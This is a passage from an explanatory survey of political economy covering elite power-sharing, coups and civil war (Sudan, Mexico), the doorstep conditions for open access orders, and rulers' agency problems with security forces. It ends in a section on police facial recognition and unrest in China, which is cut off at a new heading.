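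Roessler combined an existing dataset on which ethnic groups held power with new data on the ethnicity of people who plotted coups and rebellions. He found that excluding a group from power lowered the risk of a coup but raised the risk of civil war. In the first three years after a purge, a ruler's former co-conspirators and their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than they had been while at the top of the government.

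That very large difference is the most direct evidence that losing a place in the coalition leads to war. But rulers have most reason to purge partners who are already thinking about rebelling, and some of those partners would have rebelled anyway. Roessler's findings also complicate the idea that sharing rents keeps the peace, because a ruler who shares with armed partners lowers the risk of civil war but raises the risk of a coup.

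Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) distinguish sharing spoils from sharing power. A ruler who gives a general a gold mine has shared spoils, but the ruler can take the mine back next year if the general cannot resist. To share power, the ruler has to give up something so that breaking the deal would hurt him. Where courts and parliaments are weak, the general's own troops may be the only thing that makes the ruler's promise believable, but the general can also use them to overthrow the ruler.

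It is hard to tell whether power-sharing prevents war, because governments choose whom to share power with. Wucherpfennig's *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* reviews earlier work and describes two opposite motives. A government may share power with its most threatening challengers to win them over. Countries that share power will then tend to be those already close to war, which makes sharing look less effective than it is. But a government that fears a coup may keep dangerous rivals out and share power mainly with groups that pose little threat, which makes sharing look more effective than it is. Military budgets raise a similar problem. In Africa, high military spending seems, if anything, to increase the risk of a coup. This could mean that money doesn't buy soldiers' loyalty, or that rulers who fear a coup pay soldiers more.

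Researchers can also compare each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of permanent differences such as geography. In such comparisons, shocks that affect wages and foreign aid are linked to political violence only in countries whose institutions do little to make the people in power share with everyone else. This is consistent with the claim that shocks upset bargains among elites, but also with the simpler explanation that low wages make fighters cheaper to recruit and aid makes the government more valuable to capture.

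### Mexico: a bargain that held

Mexico, which North and colleagues covered in *In the Shadow of Violence*, is one of the better examples of elites who stopped fighting. The revolution that began in 1910 left many generals with their own followers, and some of them rebelled in 1923, 1927 and 1929. Álvaro Obregón, who dominated politics for much of the 1920s, is supposed to have joked that no general could withstand a cannon shot of 50,000 pesos. An assassin killed him in 1928, just after he had won another term as president.

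The former president Plutarco Elías Calles responded by founding a party that brought the surviving generals and regional bosses into one organisation. It later became the Institutional Revolutionary Party, or PRI, and held the presidency until 2000. From 1934 onwards each president served a single six-year term, so a politician who had missed out on a governorship or a ministry could expect a new distribution of jobs within a few years and had less reason to take up arms. One more general rebelled in 1938 and quickly failed.

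The party also made ordinary voters dependent on its favour. In *Tragic Brilliance*, Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast (2007) found that localities that did not support the PRI received smaller government transfers. They argue that the threat of losing this money led many people who disliked the party to vote for it anyway. The rents therefore secured support partly because the party could easily withdraw them.

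Mexico fits the theory well, but other things changed at the same time. The government had executed several of the generals who rebelled in the 1920s, and others had died or fled. Calles's party may have kept the peace by giving everyone a share, or peace may have been easier to keep because the most dangerous people were gone, and one case isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

### Sudan: a bargain that failed

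In Sudan, two armed partners went to war even though both had large incomes. In the 2000s, Omar al-Bashir's government armed militias to fight rebels in the western region of Darfur. In 2013 it organised many of these men into the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) under the commander Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. Bashir came to rely on the RSF as a counterweight to the regular army, in case the army tried to remove him. Roessler's later book, which draws on fieldwork in Sudan, describes a similar trade-off, in which presidents would rather risk a rebellion in a distant province than a coup in the palace.

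Both forces had their own income. The army owned a large network of companies. Hemedti's family had gold mines and a trading business, and he also earned money by sending fighters to the war in Yemen. In April 2019, after months of protests, the two forces removed Bashir together. They then governed alongside civilians until October 2021, when they pushed the civilians out. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of the army, led the ruling council, with Hemedti as his deputy.

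In December 2022 they signed an outline agreement to return to civilian government, which required the RSF to merge into the army. The army wanted this to happen within about two years and Hemedti wanted ten. They had not resolved the dispute when fighting broke out in Khartoum on 15 April 2023. The war wrecked the capital and drove millions of people from their homes.

The theory allows for this, although a simple reading would predict peace, since both men were rich under the existing arrangement and had a great deal to lose. But the merger would have taken away Hemedti's independent force, and with it his only guarantee that the army would let him keep his businesses. No offer of money could fix this, because once his troops belonged to Burhan, Burhan could take the money back. This is the same problem of rapidly shifting power that the two rivals faced in the worked example.

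Gold probably made things worse. A cement monopoly is worth little when nobody is building, but a militia can mine and smuggle gold during a war and use it to buy weapons. Burhan and Hemedti could therefore keep some of their peacetime rents while fighting.

The two cases suggest that the size of the rents matters less than whether the elites can protect their shares later. Mexican politicians could expect another chance when the president's term ended, whereas Hemedti faced a deadline after which he would have been defenceless. This is easier to see in hindsight. In 2021, an analyst could have described the same two rich commanders, who had just carried out a coup together, as a successful elite bargain.

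### Khan's rival account

The economist Mushtaq Khan, who wrote the chapter on Bangladesh in *In the Shadow of Violence*, doubts that preventing violence is the main purpose of these rents. He starts from what he calls a political settlement, a combination of power and institutions that can sustain itself. Powerful groups resist institutions that give them less than they think they can get, so a settlement lasts only if benefits are distributed roughly in proportion to power.

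Khan's account so far resembles that of North and colleagues, but his idea of power is broader. "Holding power" is his term for a group's ability to keep going in a conflict, which depends on how much harm it can inflict and endure. Soldiers help, but so do money, organisation and the ability to bring large crowds onto the streets. In Bangladesh, for example, the opposition parties repeatedly shut down the cities with general strikes. A party that can do this for weeks has holding power even if it could never win a war.

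Khan also has a different explanation for why rents and patronage are so common in poor countries. Legal businesses there are too few and earn too little to satisfy every group with holding power, so politicians pay these groups informally. In this account, rents result from the distribution of power in a poor economy, and nobody had to design them to prevent a civil war.

Finally, Khan thinks that how people use their rents matters a great deal. In the late 1970s, international quotas restricted clothing exports from established producers such as South Korea. This made it profitable to set up factories in Bangladesh, although nobody there yet knew how to run one. The Korean firm Daewoo trained workers for a Bangladeshi partner, and the rent from the quotas helped pay for the learning. Garments later became the country's main export. Another country might have wasted the same rent, so Khan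 asks which groups receive rents and whether anyone can make them use the rents productively.

Gray compares the two frameworks and prefers Khan's in an important respect, arguing that the open access order preserves key features of neoclassical economics. Her objection has some force, because the theory presents rich countries as places where competition erodes rents, much as in a textbook market, and poor countries as places where access has not yet opened. North and colleagues could reply that they don't treat natural states as defective versions of rich countries, but that wouldn't answer her objection to how they describe rich countries.

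Khan's concept of holding power is even harder to measure than violence potential, because it includes a group's willingness to suffer. If researchers infer it from who won, their reasoning is circular.

The African cabinet data don't help us choose between the two theories, since both predict that large, well-organised groups will get more posts. A better test would be to follow groups that lose their capacity for violence but can still strike, withhold taxes or bring out crowds. Such groups should lose most of their privileges if North and colleagues are right, unless they are useful to someone who has soldiers, but should keep a good part of them if Khan is right.

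## What are the doorstep conditions, and how were they met?

The doorstep conditions are three arrangements that a natural state needs before it can move to open access: rule of law for elites, perpetually lived organisations, and consolidated political control of the military. A country that has all three may still keep most people out of business and politics, but its elites can trade and make agreements without worrying about each other's connections. North and colleagues argue that elites who already deal with each other this way can more easily extend the same rights to other people.

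Meeting the doorstep conditions does not guarantee that a society will become an open access order. North and colleagues think that Athens, republican Rome and the city-states of Renaissance Italy all reached the doorstep, but none of them became open access orders. Britain, France and the United States did, but their elites could not have planned it because nobody had ever seen an open access order. Each step therefore had to suit powerful people for other reasons.

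### Rule of law for elites

Under rule of law for elites, courts apply the same rules to every member of a class, and their rulings bind even the powerful. The rules may still be unfair. English law gave freeholders rights that it denied to copyholders, who held their land by a lesser title, but every freeholder had the same rights. Wallis and North (2013) consider a rule impersonal only if it is also enforced impersonally, so a law written the same way for everyone does not qualify if a duke can ignore it.

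Most elites gain from such a system because their property is more secure. The strongest may lose, since they benefit from biased courts, and no court will keep enforcing a law that the strongest members of the coalition reject. This may be why the English took more than five centuries to establish equal rights in elite land. Henry I promised in 1100 that a landholder's heirs could inherit after paying a reasonable fee. But in the sixteenth century a powerful lord still had an advantage in court over a weaker neighbour, so how secure a piece of land was depended on who held it. The law gradually reduced the many kinds of elite landholding to one, and the Tenures Abolition Act completed the process in 1660.

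A shared right is easier to defend than a personal privilege. If a king seizes one freeholder's land in breach of a rule that protects all freeholders, every one of them has reason to worry, whereas the other earls may be pleased if he cancels one earl's special exemption. Secure title also lets land pass to whoever can use it best, because an owner no longer needs political power to keep it.

Mexico shows what can go wrong without this condition. According to North and colleagues, Mexican banks could legally be corporations with unlimited lives, but they faced the threat of nationalisation. Even banks with powerful owners could not get the courts to enforce property rights in land clearly enough to support mortgage lending.

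### Organisations that outlive their members

A partnership ends when a partner dies or leaves, and the others have to form a new one. A corporation can go bankrupt, but it survives the death or departure of any member because the law treats it as a separate person with its own property and debts.

Governments once had the same problem as partnerships, because their finances were tied to individual officials. In the early United States, a state treasurer legally owned his accounts and the money in them. When he died or left office, the state had to audit his books, which often didn't balance, and could spend years in court trying to recover what he owed.

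A state like this can't guarantee that any other organisation will last. Suppose a king charters a company for ever, but each year there is a 5 percent chance that he dies and his successor cancels the charter. The company then has only about a 21 percent chance of surviving thirty years, even if the king never changes his mind. A lender would be foolish to make it a thirty-year loan on ordinary terms.

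The Romans had many durable organisations, but the emperor was the source of all law, so he could change any law and dissolve any organisation. Many later European kings claimed that their authority came from God and that they could not give any of it away. On this view, no king could bind his successors, so if one king sold a piece of land, the next could take it back.

European lawyers found part of the answer by separating the king's office from the man who held it, an idea known as the king's two bodies. The office, with its property and obligations, continued after the man died. To stop the current king from breaking the office's promises, a second lasting body, such as a parliament, had to have the power to refuse consent when he wanted to dispose of the crown's property. That body also had to be able to keep itself in existence. The Council of Constance, which opened in 1414, claimed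 authority over the pope and provided for regular future councils, but by the middle of the century the popes had stopped calling them.

England came closer to a solution after the revolution of 1688, when leading politicians of both parties replaced James II. Parliament became responsible for the government's debt, and the king could no longer delay payments or cut the interest without a new law. In less than a decade, the debt rose from around 5 percent of estimated national income to 40 percent. England was fighting an expensive war with France, which explains part of the increase. But the earlier Stuart kings had also needed money and found few people willing to lend it, which suggests that lenders trusted parliament more.

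Elites had selfish reasons to want lasting organisations. The first English business corporation, the Russia Company of 1553, belonged to powerful friends of the government. It and later companies, such as the East India Company, held charters that gave them exclusive rights to trade or to run colonies. Perpetual companies therefore began as a better way of limiting access, because they could raise more money and protect a monopoly for longer than any individual merchant could.

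### Control of the military

Consolidated political control means that one organisation commands all of a country's armed force, and that believable rules govern when it may use that force against citizens and members of the elite. North and colleagues suggest several tests. Civilians should choose the army's commanders, and should be able to win and hold office without the army's active support. Serving officers should not sit in the legislature or run the government, and the army should not own large assets that it can buy and sell without civilian consent. Sudan under Burhan and Hemedti failed all of these tests.

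A society doesn't meet the doorstep conditions just because one faction captures the whole army. North and colleagues expect that to produce a tyranny, usually a short one, because elites without soldiers have no reason to believe the faction's promises. The Soviet Union did have consolidated control of its military, but it remained a natural state.

Elites who give up their private soldiers gain more reliable contracts across networks. While every network has its own armed men, a merchant in one can't rely on a contract with a merchant in another, because fighting between their patrons would end it. A single army removes that danger. But it also raises the old problem of who guards the guardians, because nobody else has the weapons to resist if the army turns on the people who pay for it.

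North and colleagues answer that elites without weapons must be able to discipline the army, mainly through money. Officers decide how to fight, while a separate body, such as a parliament, decides when to fight and how much to spend. The army constantly needs food, pay and credit. If landowners, merchants and bankers have strong organisations of their own, they can refuse to provide them, and a rebellious general has to find another way to pay his men. The theory therefore ties the third condition to the other two, because parliament has to survive from one year to the next and the general has to be subject to its laws.

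This explanation works better for a long struggle than for a sudden coup. A general with all the country's guns could seize the treasury on the first morning. He would be less likely to try if most of the country's wealth were credit and trade that would collapse once he did, much as Cox and colleagues argue that a complex economy is hard for a victor to loot. But this deters him only if he foresees the collapse and his soldiers care about it. North and colleagues call this the hardest concept in their book.

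A government can also make itself safer by keeping its army weak. Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, point out that civilian rulers who want a monopoly of violence must both build an effective military and control it. In their analysis, a government that considers the later political consequences of building a strong army may choose a weaker one. An army that stays out of politics may therefore be obedient, or it may just be too weak to seize power.

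### How Britain supplied its navy

The British navy shows how all three conditions can support each other. In the Middle Ages it was a typical natural-state organisation, a coalition of ships, captains and crews supplied by towns and other subjects of the king. As late as the fourteenth century, the king owned fewer than a tenth of its ships. The Tudors began to centralise the navy, but its administration remained scattered among shipyards, armouries and food suppliers.

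Officials bought supplies largely on their own credit. In 1665 the government owed Denis Gauden, who was in charge of the navy's food, £425,993. Gauden had made his own arrangements with suppliers, and a supplier without a friend in his position might wait much longer for payment. Few new firms wanted to compete on those terms. When war with France began in 1689, the English fleet was so unprepared that the House of Commons imprisoned the entire food board in the Tower of London. In 1693 the navy failed to protect a convoy, and the French captured 92 merchant ships, which they sold for 30 million livres, more than their naval budget for the previous year.

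The navy paid its suppliers with navy bills, which were promises to pay that the holder could sell. A supplier could sell a bill for cash at once on the London market, without knowing anybody at the navy. This let the navy invite several large firms to compete for its contracts, and the food got better and cheaper. If the government was slow to pay, the price of its bills fell and its next loan cost more, so investors could punish the state without having any weapons of their own.

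Around 1700 no navy could keep a large fleet at sea for much more than a month, because bad food made the crews ill. In 1759 (North and colleagues say 1758) the British admiral Hawke kept his ships off the French coast for about six months. When the French fleet came out, he defeated it at Quiberon Bay. Britain's control of the sea also stopped France from supplying its army in Canada.

The way parliament supplied its navy is a good example of how impersonal credit can make a state stronger. It is less clear that the supply contracts became impersonal too, since North and colleagues admit that they do not know who the suppliers were or what connections they had with the government. The example also explains more about how parliament fed its sailors than about why its admirals obeyed it.

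The dates are also a problem. North and colleagues say that Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States had achieved consolidated political control of their militaries by 1800. But General Bonaparte took power in France in a coup in November 1799, and his nephew sent troops to occupy the elected assembly in 1851. The United States had a civil war in the 1860s, and by North and colleagues' definition, a country in a civil war does not have consolidated control. A country can apparently lose consolidated control during the transition and still complete it.

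### From privileges to rights

*The Transition from Limited to Open Access Orders* (North, Wallis and Weingast 2009, ch. 5) divides the transition into two steps. Elites first turn their personal privileges into rights that all elites hold equally. They then extend those rights to more of the population.

In their 2007 paper with Webb, North and colleagues illustrate both steps with shares in joint-stock companies, which raise money by selling shares that the owners can resell. Suppose a duke wants to sell a share that pays £10 a year. The courts would always uphold another duke's claim to the dividend, but they would uphold a country gentleman's claim only half the time. The gentleman would therefore receive £5 a year on average, so he will offer about half as much as a duke would. If the courts protect all elite shareholders alike, the gentleman will pay the full price, so the duke gains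 by giving him equal rights.

The same reasoning applies to a rich brewer outside the elite. Once the law protects "shareholders" rather than dukes and gentlemen, the elite can draw on the brewer's savings by protecting him as well. Few people outside the elite could afford shares, so the elite gave up very little by first extending the protection to them.

The example leaves out what the duke loses. The courts used to favour him in disputes with the gentleman, and he will accept equal treatment only if a better price for his shares is worth more to him than that advantage. The example also explains only part of the transition. The freedom to start an organisation defines open access, but shareholders who want more buyers for their shares don't want more people to start rival companies. To explain that freedom, we have to look at how governments stopped deciding who could form a company.

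### Britain opens the company register

In early nineteenth-century Britain, anyone who wanted to form a corporation needed a charter, usually through an act of parliament. Parliament had a regular procedure for this, but existing businesses used it to block newcomers. In 1825, at the height of a boom, 624 new companies approached parliament and only a few got their charters. Many of those who complained were rich and well connected. When the financiers Nathan Rothschild and Alexander Baring supported a new insurance company in 1824, parliament ended a century-old marine insurance monopoly, but this did not help the next applicant get a charter.

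In 1844 parliament adopted a general solution drafted by a committee under William Gladstone. People could now create most kinds of company by registering them with an official, without political approval. Within fourteen months, 1,639 companies had provisionally registered, compared with about 700 in existence in 1843. From 1856, shareholders could also limit their losses to the money they had invested. North and colleagues say that Britain went from 700 business corporations to 10,000 in twenty years. The change was very large, but the 10,000 figure seems to come from adding up registrations, including provisional ones, without subtracting companies that failed or never opened.

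Political organisations opened up partly by accident. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished or reduced the seats of 86 small boroughs and gave seats to industrial cities such as Manchester. It was mainly meant to share power more evenly among people who already had property, but it also required voters to register. This gave local activists a reason to get their supporters onto the lists and challenge their opponents' registrations. The Conservative leader Robert Peel organised registration societies to do this, his opponents copied him, and Britain soon had permanent parties that competed for votes. Later reforms gave the vote to many more men.

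French businesses followed a similar route with more interruptions. Investors needed approval from the Council of State to form a full limited-liability corporation, and those who were unable to get approval pressed for reform. They gained another argument after 1856, when French firms began registering in Britain instead. France allowed incorporation without this approval in 1867, and the average number of new corporations rose from 14 a year to 219.

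### General incorporation in the United States

Americans came to the same policy because they feared corruption. Most political thinkers of the late eighteenth century regarded parties and corporations as dangers to a republic. They were afraid that a faction in power would give economic privileges to its friends and use their money to stay in power. Politics in a natural state works much this way, and the same thing soon happened in some American states.

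In New York, a political group led by Martin Van Buren changed the state constitution in 1821 so that a new bank charter needed a two-thirds majority in the legislature, which only his group could hope to assemble. It gave charters to its allies, who donated money to the party in return. Other legislatures sold charters for fees or shares. In several states, corporations provided more than a fifth of government revenue, and in some as much as half. This kept taxes down, which gave voters a reason to tolerate the corporations' privileges.

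States also borrowed heavily in the 1830s to invest in banks, canals and railways, after promoters promised that the projects would pay for themselves. The economy turned down in 1839, and by 1842 eight states and the territory of Florida had defaulted. Many voters concluded that special interests had misled them. Twelve states wrote new constitutions between 1842 and 1851. Eleven restricted how the state could borrow, and eight required general incorporation laws, which let anyone form a corporation by following a standard procedure.

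The New York journalist William Leggett had argued for such a law in the 1830s. He accepted corporations but thought any group should be able to form one on the same terms. If anyone could get a charter, politicians would have none to sell. This was a change from trying to keep corporations scarce, and it came as Americans were starting to accept permanent political parties.

The 2007 paper describes this as a tipping point. By the 1830s most states had given the vote to all white men, and there were enough of these voters to force open the banks and transport companies when the crisis came. But many features of limited access survived for another century, especially in the South.

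The American case doesn't fit easily with the claim that the transition has to serve the dominant coalition's interests. In Britain and France, much of the pressure came from rich people who couldn't get charters. In the United States, it also came from ordinary taxpayers angry about public debts. North and colleagues could say that white male voters had joined the coalition by then, but the claim can never be wrong if the coalition expands to include whoever wins.

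### A statistical test

The IMF working paper *Institutional Transformations, Polity and Economic Outcomes* (Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn, 2012) tested the doorstep conditions on modern data from 108 countries at all levels of income. It used an index for each condition, built from 31 indicators in all, taken from existing databases. The rule-of-law index covered whether rules for elites existed, how independent the courts were, and whether elites obeyed court decisions. The index for perpetual organisations covered how stable the political system was and how easily people could create independent organisations. The military index covered political control of the armed forces, military interference in politics, and armed violence in society.

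They rescaled the scores so that an average country gets about 1. High-income countries averaged 1.27 on the three conditions together, middle-income countries 0.91 and low-income countries 0.80. This could mean that the conditions make countries richer, or that richer countries find it easier to meet them. Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn write the problem as two equations:

Y = αD + e

D = βY + v

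Y is an outcome such as income, and D is a doorstep score. The effect of D on Y is α, the effect of Y on D is β, and e and v stand for all other influences. The data provide three numbers: how much Y varies, how much D varies, and how much they vary together. But there are four unknowns, which are α, β, and how much e and v each vary.

The usual solution is to find something that affects income only through the doorstep conditions, but they thought this was impossible. Instead, they divided 93 countries into 57 that had been European colonies and 36 that had not. They assumed that α and β are the same in both groups but that the variances of e and v differ. There are three equations for each group, so the six equations can be solved for the six unknowns: α, β and the two variances in each group. This method is called identification through heteroskedasticity (unequal variance).

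The table shows their main estimates for 2009. An asterisk marks an effect that they report as statistically significant.

| Effect on | Rule of law for elites | Perpetual organisations | Control of the military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.31* | 0.27* | 0.00 |
| Income per head | 0.36* | 0.46* | −0.09 |
| Rule of law for elites | | 0.38* | 0.18 |
| Perpetual organisations | 0.21* | | −0.09 |
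| Control of the military | 0.09* | 0.26* | |

Rule of law and perpetual organisations seem to strengthen each other, and both seem to raise democracy and income. Control of the military seems to result from the other two conditions and to have no significant effect on anything else in the table. Democracy in turn improves all three conditions, with a coefficient of 0.53 for rule of law, and higher income improves rule of law and perpetual organisations. When Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn added inequality to the model, control of the military appeared to reduce it.

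Control of the military may still matter for democracy, even if the military index shows no effect. The index ranks Bahrain and Kazakhstan above the United States, and it seems to give high scores to countries where the army is quiet, including those where it obeys an autocrat. North and colleagues warn that control by a single faction leads to tyranny. An index that mixes this kind of control with the kind their theory requires could easily show no effect on democracy, even if the second kind were essential.

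The method also assumes that α is the same in both groups. A country's colonial past may well have changed how its courts affect its income, in which case the estimates are wrong. In a larger model with eight variables, the variances differed significantly between the groups for only four, which Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn consider sufficient. When they instead grouped countries by whether their continent runs mainly east to west or north to south, most results held, but the estimated effect of rule of law on inequality changed sign. They also warn that the three indices may agree partly because they draw on the same databases. The researchers who built one of these databases chose indicators with the doorstep theory in mind.

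The bigger limitation is that data from 2009 alone can't show a process that took Britain centuries. The study also measures democracy and income rather than open access itself. Its most useful result for the theory may be its simplest, that the only full democracies in the sample had high scores for rule of law among elites, as we would expect if that condition were necessary.

### What drives the transition?

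According to Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn, the political scientist Robert Bates objected in 2010 that North and colleagues spend a lot of effort classifying societies but don't identify the forces that would explain the patterns. The doorstep conditions are open to this criticism. A country must meet them before it can change, but it can meet them indefinitely without changing, and the theory doesn't predict when the change will come.

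Bates had proposed in an earlier book that war was the driving force, as had the sociologist Charles Tilly. From the sixteenth century onwards, better fortifications, artillery and infantry made fighting much more expensive. Rulers who protected merchants and honoured their debts could raise more money, so they won, and other rulers had to copy them or risk defeat.

North and colleagues accept most of this history but reply that Europeans had been fighting each other since before the Roman Empire without producing anything like parliamentary control of an army. Spain financed an enormous army and navy through personal connections at court. Russia paid its soldiers with land. Neither country developed the strong elite organisations outside the state that North and colleagues think made the difference in Britain, France and the Netherlands.

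This is a reasonable objection to war as a complete explanation, but it doesn't fully answer Bates, because it leaves open why such organisations grew in some places and not in others. North and colleagues do have an account of the second step, in which businessmen who can't get a charter demand one for everybody. They describe the first step as a long series of small changes, and say that the web in which specialised elites and control of the military cause each other is "too tangled to sort out neatly".

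The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer a more definite explanation, that elites share power when they fear a revolution. North and colleagues object that elites are rarely united enough to make such a decision, and that they worry more about each other than about revolution. The IMF study gives Acemoglu and Robinson some support, since it found that greater inequality led to more democracy. Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn suggest that modern elites may be forced to reform, whereas British elites did so without intending to.

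War may still help to explain why some countries have found the military condition so hard to meet. In their 2007 paper, North and colleagues note that a badly run state in 1600 risked being absorbed by a neighbour. Since the Second World War, international rules have protected most borders, and foreign aid or oil has kept many weak governments in office. Armies in Latin America and Africa have mainly had a domestic role. Only a few places on the front line of the Cold War, including South Korea and Taiwan, faced the old pressure to build an economy that could support a serious army. North and colleagues think this has made civilian control harder to achieve, but say researchers still need to find out why.

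East Asia also provides the main evidence for a different path. Nicolas Meisel and Jacques Ould Aoudia argued in 2008 that poor countries have started to grow quickly in two ways, one of which resembles the doorstep conditions. In the other, which several Asian countries followed, a strong government coordinates the economy and gives investors enough certainty to go ahead, even though personal ties still matter more than formal law. Better courts and independent organisations come much later, once the country is richer. Meisel and Ould Aoudia think North and colleagues neglect this path.

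Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn reply that growth needs some rule of law for elites from the beginning. They argue that a government can't get its elites to put development first and agree on a strategy unless those elites already accept common rules. They may be right, but a strong president can also make elites cooperate by threatening them, and that isn't rule of law. If any successful cooperation counts as rule of law, then growth without it is impossible by definition. Their estimates don't settle the matter, because they found that rule of law raises income and that higher income also improves rule of law.

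North and colleagues could give a better reply, which is that their theory allows a country to become much richer under a strong government without starting the transition. That would make the Asian path compatible with their theory, at least for countries that grew richer but went no further. South Korea and Taiwan went on to become competitive democracies. Studying the order in which they acquired courts, independent firms and control of their armies would be a fairer test of the doorstep conditions than another comparison of countries in a single year.

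## Why do rulers need armed subordinates, and has AI changed that yet?

A ruler who wants to arrest ten thousand people needs subordinates to make the arrests, and those subordinates may refuse. On 8 October 1989, as protests spread through East Germany, its leader Erich Honecker and his minister for state security Erich Mielke ordered the secret police, the Stasi, to detain large numbers of citizens indefinitely. The local Stasi precincts ignored the order. The Stasi was the largest secret police force in the world relative to population, and it had grown throughout the 1980s. Honecker lost his post ten days after the order, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

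A ruler who relies on armed subordinates has what economists call an agency problem. One person, the principal, depends on another, the agent, who has different interests and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. The problem is more dangerous for a ruler than for someone hiring a builder, because a force strong enough to protect him is usually also strong enough to remove him. In Sudan, Bashir's own militia joined the army in overthrowing him.

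### Paying for protection

The Stasi case appears in Dragu and Gieczewski's *Strength in Numbers?* (2024), which is about why security forces that look strong sometimes fail when a ruler needs them. In their model, a ruler gives a budget B to an agent who runs the army or secret police. The agent spends S on security and pockets the rest. The ruler can't see how much the agent has stolen until a crisis comes, when it is too late to do anything about it.

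The regime survives with probability αS, where α measures the agent's competence. If it falls, the agent loses a fraction γ of the stolen money and keeps whatever he has hidden abroad. He therefore chooses S to maximise

(B − S)(1 − γ + γαS)

The first bracket is what he steals, and the second is the fraction of it he can expect to keep. The best choice for him is

S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ)

or nothing at all if this number is negative. Even an agent who would lose everything with the regime (γ = 1) steals half the budget, because he protects the ruler only in order to protect his loot.

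Dragu and Gieczewski also let the ruler be unsure how competent the agent is, but the main result doesn't depend on this. Suppose the agent is fully competent (α = 1) and the ruler has a total wealth of 1. The ruler picks the budget that maximises the wealth he has left multiplied by his chance of surviving to enjoy it, which gives these results:

| Share of his money the agent loses if the regime falls | Ruler's security budget | Spent on security | Stolen | Chance that the regime survives |
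|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 19% |
| 60% | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 8% |

The survival chances are artificially low because of how the model converts money into safety. But as the agent's fate becomes less tied to the ruler's, the ruler spends more and gets less protection, so a large security budget may be a sign of weakness. Dragu and Gieczewski give the Russian army of 2022 as another example, since observers who judged it by its budget expected it to defeat Ukraine quickly.

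The model fits the Stasi less well than the example's place in the paper suggests. Stasi officers had almost everything to lose if East Germany collapsed, so under the model they should have tried hard to save it. Perhaps they thought mass arrests would no longer work, which would amount to a low α. Another likely reason, which the model leaves out, is that officers who carried out the arrests might later be prosecuted for them. The model also leaves out coups, since the agent can steal from the ruler but can't replace him.

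### The danger from inside

Coups are a more common danger to dictators than popular uprisings. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Government insiders, such as army officers, removed 205 of them, or about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise.

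Other counts differ a good deal. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups, cites one dataset with about 145 irregular exits of all kinds from 1945 to 2015, more than half of them through coups, and another with 245 removals by coup alone from 1950 to 2024. The totals depend on what researchers count as a coup. Svolik's categories also understate the public's influence somewhat, because officers often turn on a ruler after months of protests, as they did in Sudan in 2019. Still, going by these counts, a dictator has reason to worry more about his generals than about the crowd.

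One response is to appoint people too incompetent to be dangerous. Egorov and Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026) models a ruler who doesn't know whether her regime is vulnerable and has to ask an adviser. If the adviser finds that it is, he can warn her, or tell her that all is well and hope for a job under the next government.

Suppose the regime is vulnerable 30 percent of the time. If an adviser whose information is right 95 percent of the time sees signs of weakness, he can be about 89 percent sure that the regime is vulnerable, and he may well decide to betray the ruler. An adviser who is right only 60 percent of the time can be just 39 percent sure after seeing the same signs, so he is more likely to stay loyal. A ruler who fears betrayal may therefore prefer the less accurate adviser and accept his bad advice.

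Egorov and Sonin argue that repression makes a ruler care more about her subordinates' loyalty and less about their competence, because a ruler who has killed her opponents can expect the same treatment if she falls. They note that Putin has given high office to as many as seven of his former bodyguards, and they think poor advice helps explain the invasion of Ukraine. They acknowledge that their evidence is mostly anecdotal.

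An AI system with no ambitions of its own might seem to solve all of these problems, since it could watch the population, advise the ruler and perhaps eventually use armed force. The best evidence so far is about surveillance.

### Facial recognition in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied whether facial recognition helps Chinese authorities prevent unrest. They identified 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from news reports. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

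When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, local police purchases of facial recognition technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes it hard to tell whether the technology works, because police buy it where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make it look like a cause of protests.

Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. When there are protests elsewhere in China, local weather such as thunder and rain affects whether people in a particular prefecture protest too. An algorithm chose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest. The researchers could then check whether the same weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI.

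Police AI weakened the effect of weather on unrest. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, weather that raised predicted unrest by one standard deviation raised actual unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter lower. One standard deviation more of AI and high-resolution cameras combined cut the effect of the weather by more than half. Cameras without AI made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools, which suggests that the result isn't simply due to well-run cities buying more technology.

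The estimates are fairly imprecise, though. The effect of AI alone is statistically significant at the 5 percent level only when the researchers control for population. Beraja and colleagues also can't treat police purchases as random, as they can the weather. In quarters with average weather, prefectures with more AI and cameras had more unrest, probably because the police had bought the equipment for places they were already worried about.

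They also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the new officers worked at desks instead of on patrol. This may matter more than the effect on protests to a ruler who depends on armed men. It suggests that AI replaced some of the officers who face crowds and created work for officers who read its output, though it was still far from replacing the whole force.

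The purchases also helped the industry. Two years after winning their first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, companies had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent, many of them for commercial customers. A government that buys AI to control its citizens may therefore help companies develop better tools for control sooner.

Beraja and colleagues caution that their results don't mean China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their data also end before the large improvements in AI of the 2020s. Gomes's later paper, *AI-tocracy dynamics* (2026), explores the same idea with a theoretical model. In the model, a highly autocratic government can keep AI advancing quickly if its surveillance works well, but AI and the economy both decline if it doesn't. This is a useful elaboration, but it isn't a new test of whether surveillance works well.

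### Ten threats among a million people, or among 300

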